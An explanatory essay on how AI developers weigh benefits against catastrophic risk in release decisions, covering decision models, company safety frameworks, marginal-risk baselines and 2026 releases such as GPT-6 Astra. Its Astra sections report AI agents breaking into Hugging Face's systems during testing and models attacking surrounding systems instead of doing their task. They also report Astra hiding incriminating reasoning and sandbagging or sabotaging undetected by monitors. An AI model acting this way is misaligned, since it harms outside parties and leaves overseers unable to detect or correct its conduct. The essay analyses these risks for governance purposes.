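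Some catastrophes are missing from the tests because nobody has thought of them. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way for regulators to estimate the damage in Acemoglu and Lensman's model before it happens. One team would write detailed disaster scenarios, and insurance underwriters would independently estimate the probability and cost of each. American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. The government has asked them to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta. Writing scenarios can identify more events to consider, but their probabilities are still judgements.

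Doubt about p should affect the decision. Suppose the chance of catastrophe from full release is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1%. An assessor might settle on 0.1%, which is ten times the lower figure and a tenth of the higher, and value full release at 30. But the average of the two is 0.505%, which is above the break-even figure, so the correct expected value is −10.7.

### What waiting is worth and what it costs

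If further testing could show which of those two figures is right, the developer could release the system fully in the safe case and withhold it in the dangerous one. That plan is worth half of 39, or 19.5, before accounting for delay. Restricted access is worth 15 immediately, so waiting for the test is better only if the delay reduces the plan's value by less than about 4.5.

Waiting has this value because a release can be hard to undo. If the developer could always withdraw the system in time, it could release first and learn from the result. With p at 1%, full release breaks even only if the developer can stop at least 60% of catastrophes by withdrawing the system.

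*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of companies adopting AI, compares immediate adoption, waiting, and a small pilot. A pilot costs something but shows the company how the technology works for it, while waiting keeps the choice open without providing that information. Restricted access resembles a pilot, but the paper also cites the condition that such an option must have a limited downside, which a restricted release that could still cause a loss of 10,000 doesn't meet.

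How long to wait depends on how quickly safety improves. Suppose p starts at 1% and each year of delay reduces the benefit of full release by 10%. If safety work halves p every year, the best time to release is after five years, when release is worth 20.5. If it cuts p by 90% a year, the best time is after two years, when release is worth 31.4. If it cuts p by only 10% a year, the benefit shrinks as fast as the danger, and the developer should never release. Houlden's *The AI Dilemma* (2024), which extends Jones's paper, also considered pauses. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code and found that, under some assumptions, pausing was the best choice after all.

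In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) makes the most forceful case against long delays. He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness, since everyone alive today will otherwise die within decades. He assumes that people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence, and 1,400 if it succeeds in stopping ageing. Launching it then raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97%. The break-even formula gives the same threshold, since the gain is 1,360 years, the loss is 40, and 1,360 / (1,360 + 40) ≈ 97%.

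Bostrom finds that when safety improves over time, the best delay is usually less than ten years unless the initial risk is very high and progress is slow. He favours developing the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment, though he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

The 97% depends on how much distant years count. If death rates are constant and people discount the future by 3% a year, it falls to about 44%. If superintelligence extended remaining life expectancy to only 60 years, it would be 33% even without discounting.

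It also counts only people already alive, a restriction Bostrom adopts openly and leaves for later work to relax. Suppose extinction would also prevent 100,000 years of future people's lives for each person alive today. The break-even risk is then 1,360 / 101,400, or about 1.3%. Someone who accepts all of Bostrom's medical assumptions can therefore still reach the opposite decision by counting future generations. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI development, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

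## How AI developers have weighed benefit and danger in actual releases

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI made decisions much like the one in the release model, but neither company's policy quantifies the benefit or the chance of catastrophe. Each company tests whether a new system has any of a list of dangerous abilities. If it does, the company is supposed to add safeguards or hold the system back. Developers differ over what they compare the danger with, and over whether a large benefit can justify it.

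### Where benefits enter the policies

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has four thresholds. A system crosses one of them if it could:

- significantly help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons
- replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones
- carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely
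- automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams, which Anthropic currently tests only for AI research

Anthropic leaves benefits out of these thresholds and considers them later, in the Risk Reports it publishes every three to six months. It promises to explain in these reports whether it believes the risks are "justified by corresponding benefits". The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision. Anthropic doesn't specify how to measure a benefit or how much risk a given benefit can justify.

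OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers "severe harm" from biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that speed up AI research. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A system reaches the High level if it significantly increases an existing danger, and the Critical level if it creates an unprecedented kind of danger. Before releasing a system at either level, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

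OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether a system's safeguards are sufficient. It considers the system's capability, the harm it could do, how well the safeguards work, and the danger that other developers' systems already pose. None of these is a benefit, so formally a more useful system has to meet the same standard as a less useful one. However, OpenAI doesn't define what counts as sufficient, and its leadership can accept the remaining risk, so benefits could influence the judgement without appearing in the record.

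Google DeepMind and Meta each give benefits a more limited role. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), reproduces the relevant clauses. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework allows for weaker security if "the benefits of the open release of model weights outweigh the risks". The weights are the numbers that make up a trained system, and anyone with a copy of them can run the system. Meta's February 2025 framework sets its critical threshold by danger alone, but Meta also considers benefits when deciding how to release systems below it. *Our Approach to Frontier AI*, Meta's announcement of the framework, described benefit to society as the main reason for developing the technology.

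| Policy | What the developer assesses on the loss side | Baseline | Where benefits enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Dangerous abilities, then the risk left after safeguards | Total risk, with rivals as a possible further argument | The final decision |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Dangerous abilities, then the risk left after safeguards | Tools available in 2021, plus rivals' systems when judging safeguards | Not among the listed criteria |
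| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Critical capabilities | Can include public models with weaker security | The security level, for open release |
| Meta, February 2025 | Whether the system uniquely enables a catastrophe | Everything else already available | Release decisions below the critical threshold |

OpenAI's written rule works like a limit on losses, while Anthropic's allows benefits to be weighed against dangers. Suppose a system became more likely to produce a great medical discovery but no more dangerous, as in the move from gamble A to gamble B. The case for releasing it would stay the same under OpenAI's criteria and improve under Anthropic's. Both results are consistent with dominance. But Anthropic's approach could also permit a greater danger in exchange for a greater benefit, as in gamble D, and the people exposed to that danger have no part in the decision.

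Like variance, a threshold based on ability alone would not separate benefit from danger. OpenAI describes biological capabilities as a route to "discoveries and cures" as well as to weapons, so scores on a test of biological skill rise when either the potential benefit or the potential harm grows. A developer that withheld every system above a certain skill level would reject safe and useful systems along with dangerous ones. Anthropic and OpenAI mostly avoid this by using the threshold to trigger safeguards and then assessing the danger that remains. At OpenAI's stricter Critical level, the 2025 framework requires the company to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

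### Marginal risk and the moving baseline

Most of the disagreement comes from the third column of the table. Absolute risk is the total danger, while marginal risk is the difference between the danger with a release and the danger at some baseline without it. Williams and colleagues describe four possible baselines: what a human could do, the state of the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model.

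They think measuring marginal risk is generally sensible, partly because absolute risk is hard to estimate for rare catastrophes. Measuring from a fixed date also counts the risk added by successive releases together. To judge whether a system helps a novice make a biological weapon, OpenAI compares it with the tools available in 2021, so the test doesn't get easier to pass as AI improves.

A release rule becomes easier to meet if its baseline moves with each release. Suppose a rule allows any system that adds no more than 0.1 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe, compared with the systems already on the market. Ten successive releases can pass and together add a full percentage point, which was enough to make full release a bad choice in the release model. GovAI's researchers call this gradual increase the "boiling frog" problem. A limit of 0.4 percentage points above a baseline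 fixed before the first release would have stopped the fifth.

By one count, at least six of the thirteen organisations that had published safety frameworks by October 2025 referred, openly or by implication, to marginal risk relative to competitors. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones. To do so, it must confirm the facts rigorously, judge that relaxing won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. The last condition prevents OpenAI from becoming the least careful developer, but if the rival weakens its safeguards again, OpenAI can weaken its own further.

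Meta's wording has a further problem, because it counts a system as critical only if the catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model". If two companies have systems that could each enable the same attack, neither system is necessary for it, so neither counts as critical. Williams and colleagues compare a similar argument to one that asbestos mines could make. If a worker was exposed at several mines, and exposure at any two would have caused the illness, each mine could claim that its own dust made no difference. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold all of the mines liable.

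### The reply that withholding achieves little

A serious argument for releasing a system is that if a rival's system already lets attackers do the same damage, withholding a similar one protects nobody and only deprives legitimate users of its benefits.

In the release model, full release at top capability had a benefit of 40 and a 1% chance of catastrophe, and it would break even if that chance were about 0.4%. By this argument, full release is therefore worthwhile if at least 60% of the catastrophes it might cause would have happened anyway.

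But a rival's system that already helps attackers probably also helps doctors, programmers and scientists. If most of the benefit of 40 is already available from the rival, the new release might add only 5. Its break-even probability is then 0.05%, so for the release to break even, at least 95% of the catastrophes would have to happen anyway. A developer that measures danger against a rival's system should measure benefit the same way, because counting the full benefit but only the additional danger makes almost any release look good.

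The overlap is also probably smaller than it first appears. According to Williams and colleagues, when a company weakens its safeguards to match a rival's, misuse stays at the same level only if attackers know about the rival's system, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both systems together. They consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely. Some attackers will use the product they already know, and two systems with different strengths may accomplish more together than either would alone.

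Other dangers hardly overlap from one system to the next. Bad medical advice from a chatbot harms the people who use that chatbot, so the harm grows as more people use careless systems. A second system that might escape human control nearly doubles the chance of an escape, and escaped systems might also make one another more dangerous.

Even a company that accepts the argument in principle has to establish how capable the rival's system is and how well its safeguards work. It may not have the facts to do this, and some of the safeguards may be secret. It also has a commercial reason to overestimate the system's capabilities and underestimate its safeguards.

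Anthropic now gives more weight to what its rivals do when it sets limits on itself. Its original 2023 policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. Later versions committed it to bringing the absolute risk of its models down to an acceptable level. From October 2024, however, it could lower its safeguards if a rival crossed a threshold without equivalent safeguards. The February 2026 rewrite turned the most demanding safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't promise to follow alone. Its reason is that if one careful developer pauses, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

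GovAI's researchers have the same fear about the opposite policy, letting every company match the weakest safeguards on the market, because the least responsible company would then set the standard for all. Which danger is greater depends on how competitors respond. A pause achieves little if rivals carry on, but more if they follow the example or regulators take it as a model. Lowering safeguards could likewise lead other companies to lower theirs, and a company that considers only the direct effect of its own release overlooks this.

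Anthropic requires both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, to approve the Risk Report if marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. The company also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if its own contribution is small. This is the right way to report risk against a moving baseline, because readers can see the total as well as the increase.

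Anthropic's promise to delay is narrower. If it is about to have a system that can automate AI research and clearly no competitor is close, it will wait until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its competitors with such systems have strong safeguards, it will match those safeguards. Neither commitment applies when a careless competitor is close behind, which is when the total danger may be greatest. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it would use its own judgement to decide.

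The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats "safety mitigations", such as limits on what a system will do, separately from "security mitigations", which protect it from theft. Williams and colleagues read the code as allowing comparison with openly available models for security, since there is less reason to guard something that others give away. It is less clear whether a developer may also relax its safety measures because a competitor has weaker ones. OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework in May to show how its practices fit the code and California law, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of those practices.

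### Mythos Preview: access for defenders first

The release decisions of 2026 mostly concerned computer security, where the same skill can help both defenders and attackers. For example, a system that finds a flaw in a browser can help the browser's maker fix it or help a criminal exploit it.

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its model Claude Mythos Preview from general release and gave access only to selected defenders. Hacking ability isn't one of the four thresholds in Anthropic's policy, and the policy's change log shows no such threshold added or dropped after the February rewrite. That same month Anthropic (2026) had clarified that it could pause development even when the policy didn't require it. Someone who knew only the thresholds couldn't have predicted that Anthropic would restrict a model because of its hacking ability.

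When a head start helps defenders prevent attacks, the benefit belongs on the loss side of the assessment. If a hospital's software supplier uses the model to repair a flaw, for example, the hospital avoids an attack. The company might call this a benefit of its product, but it is a reduction in loss, so an assessor who limits losses can count it in full without letting gains offset harm. The assessor must still account separately for anyone the release exposes to new attacks, because repairing a browser doesn't protect people who use a different program that nobody has checked.

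The value of the head start depends on how long it lasts and who takes part. A few large organisations can repair software that millions of people use, but they can't inspect everyone's private systems. Once attackers have a similar tool, defenders who are still excluded become easier targets.

### GPT-6 Astra: release with restrictions

OpenAI's decision on its model GPT-6 Astra came after a warning incident in its own testing. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The break-in harmed an outside company even though OpenAI had released nothing new to the public. Withholding a system scores 0 in the release model, but a developer that keeps training and testing a dangerous system it has withheld still exposes other people to risk.

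On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company couldn't rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, which had played no part in the July incident. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited that finding and the Hugging Face incident as the reasons for urgent work on safeguards. The company had paused some training for two weeks and held back certain larger runs for longer.

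By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. *Path to Astra* (2026) cites as evidence a score of 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Astra might have seen the answers during training, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws in V8, part of Google's Chrome browser, that had become public more recently. Astra greatly outperformed OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In a test led by human experts, Astra built a complete attack on a well-protected browser, which let it run commands on the computer.

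OpenAI nevertheless judged that its safeguards reduced the danger enough for release. Several of its test results compare Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused forbidden hacking requests designed to get past its restrictions | 59% | 91.5% |
| Tried to break into surrounding systems instead of doing its task | 56% of tests | None |
| Warnings for more serious misbehaviour in a simulation of over 54,000 internal tasks | Baseline | About half as many |

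The third row comes from OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release on 3 September. OpenAI ran the tests in the second row without its usual hacking safeguards, to see what the models would do by themselves.

These are real improvements, but they don't show that the danger fell. Every comparison is with the company's previous model, which was worse at hacking. If Astra misbehaves half as often but each incident does three times the damage, the average loss is 50% higher. A refusal rate of 91.5% also means that 8.5% of requests get through. If each attempt were independent, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. The true figure could be much lower, because repeated attempts aren't independent in practice and OpenAI also uses automatic filters and monitors accounts, but it can't be worked out from the refusal rate alone.

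The zero in the second row means more if there were many tests. By the rule of thumb from the previous section, zero attempts in 100 tests would still be compatible with a rate of up to 3%.

OpenAI monitors its models partly by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out while working on a task, and this safeguard was weaker for Astra. OpenAI found that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought and less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade the monitors, Astra could underperform on purpose, and sometimes carry out sabotage, without being detected. OpenAI notes that these results come mainly from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke safety rules less often overall. But if Astra did break them, the monitors would be less likely to catch it.

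The restrictions had drawbacks. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra's most advanced hacking capabilities, with other approved defenders to follow. OpenAI warned that its checks could interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that the limits would also keep some businesses and government agencies from fixing weaknesses while AI-assisted attacks were increasing. The new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

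OpenAI's two September documents give detailed figures on the danger, but none on how many flaws defenders would repair with Astra or how many they would miss because of the restrictions. OpenAI had some reason not to calculate a total, because under its framework the release depended on whether the safeguards were sufficient. But benefits clearly influenced the form of the release, since OpenAI wanted access for defenders to expand. In effect, it first set a standard for the danger and then looked for the most useful release that met it.

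The weak point is the standard for judging the release. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, and that development should stop until it had specified suitable safeguards. Constantin reported in August that a rewrite was under way. *Path to Astra* identifies the two routes to harm that the safeguards must block, misuse by attackers and unauthorised action by the model, but doesn't give a maximum acceptable probability for either. An outsider therefore can't check whether the release met the standard or OpenAI changed the standard to suit it.

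### What the defensive benefit looked like

Figures on benefits appeared two months later, for a different model. On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised system also rated Critical, to a small group of vetted customers. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI's researchers used it to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla, the browser's maker, classed as serious. It also helped them write working attacks for 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown.

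These numbers support the case for giving defenders powerful tools. They also measure the danger, because criminals could use a working attack on an unrepaired flaw. Defenders benefit only when the software's maintainers write a repair and users install it. Mozilla had begun releasing fixes, and OpenAI had sent the Linux maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed repairs. The number of flaws repaired before attackers found them would be a better measure of benefit than the number discovered, though it would be much harder to obtain.

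The same figures support caution about general release. If one company's researchers could produce hundreds of new attacks with the model, so could many other people, and the volunteers who maintain free software can't repair hundreds of flaws overnight. Restricting access gives them time. But the restriction has to loosen or end eventually, because a vetting programme can't include every small business with a website to protect.

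### GPT-6.1 Astra: held back

OpenAI delayed the release of Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) cited it as an example of a model held back because more time was needed to meet the company's safety standards. OpenAI had also begun to require stronger evidence, throughout training, that a model behaves as intended. It acknowledged that such requirements slow its releases, but argued that they give it more confidence to go ahead.

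Holding a model back deals with some dangers that restricted access doesn't. Vetting customers can keep a hacking tool away from criminals, but it does much less to stop a model from exceeding its instructions, which can happen while the model is working for an honest customer. Dangers that come from the model itself require the developer to improve it or limit what it can do.

Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra deprived the public of relatively little, because people could already use the existing Astra model and had to wait only for the improvement over it. A company under commercial pressure may see a delay differently, since it can lose customers to a rival's new model even if the public hardly notices the improvement.

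By November OpenAI had also changed how it trains its most advanced models. It now trains them without live internet access and tests the containment by having teams of its strongest models try to break out. It requires a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and another before release to customers. These changes extend the assessment to the period before release, when the Hugging Face break-in happened.

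### When access can't be withdrawn

OpenAI could pause, monitor or restrict Astra because customers use it on computers that OpenAI controls. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up that control. Anyone can copy the weights, run the model privately and train it further, including to stop it from refusing dangerous requests.

Releasing a model's weights eliminates most of the safeguards OpenAI relies on. Its 2025 framework describes three ways to show that malicious users can't do severe harm: the model reliably refuses to help, monitors catch misuse in time, or only trustworthy people have access. Monitoring and controlled access don't work on a downloaded copy. The model can still refuse, but an attacker could train it further, so OpenAI's testing rules call for evaluating a model after further training if its weights will be public.

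In the release model, a full release with a 1% chance of catastrophe could break even only if the developer could withdraw the system in time. A developer can't withdraw open weights, so the chance of catastrophe has to be below 0.4% from the start.

Meta argues that free access to powerful technology encourages competition and innovation, and that American leadership in AI depends on openness. It also claims that openness improves safety, because outside researchers can examine an open model and report problems the developer missed. Another argument concerns computer security. Unlike a vetted programme, an open model helps defenders the company has never heard of, and no company can cut off their access.

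The argument is strong for systems that add little to what attackers can already do. It is weaker for a system at the Critical level, because outside researchers who discover a dangerous ability in an open model can't undo its release. Under an agreement with the developer, they could examine the system before release, when there is still time to act on what they find.

Judging models by marginal risk also works badly with open release, because an open model stays in the baseline permanently, so one mistaken release makes every later system of similar ability look harmless. Williams and colleagues warn that if Meta released a model with weaker safeguards because of its benefits, other companies could cite that model to justify weakening their own. They also point out that switching from a company's online service to an open model can be difficult for an attacker, who may need suitable computers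 and technical skill. A closed model's safeguards can therefore still be useful even if an open model has the same dangerous ability.

Delaying the release of a model's weights can sometimes reduce the conflict between benefit and danger. A developer can first offer the model through its own service, let defenders repair the software flaws it finds, and publish the weights once its hacking skills have become less dangerous. Delay works less well for instructions that help someone make a biological weapon, because those could remain dangerous for decades.
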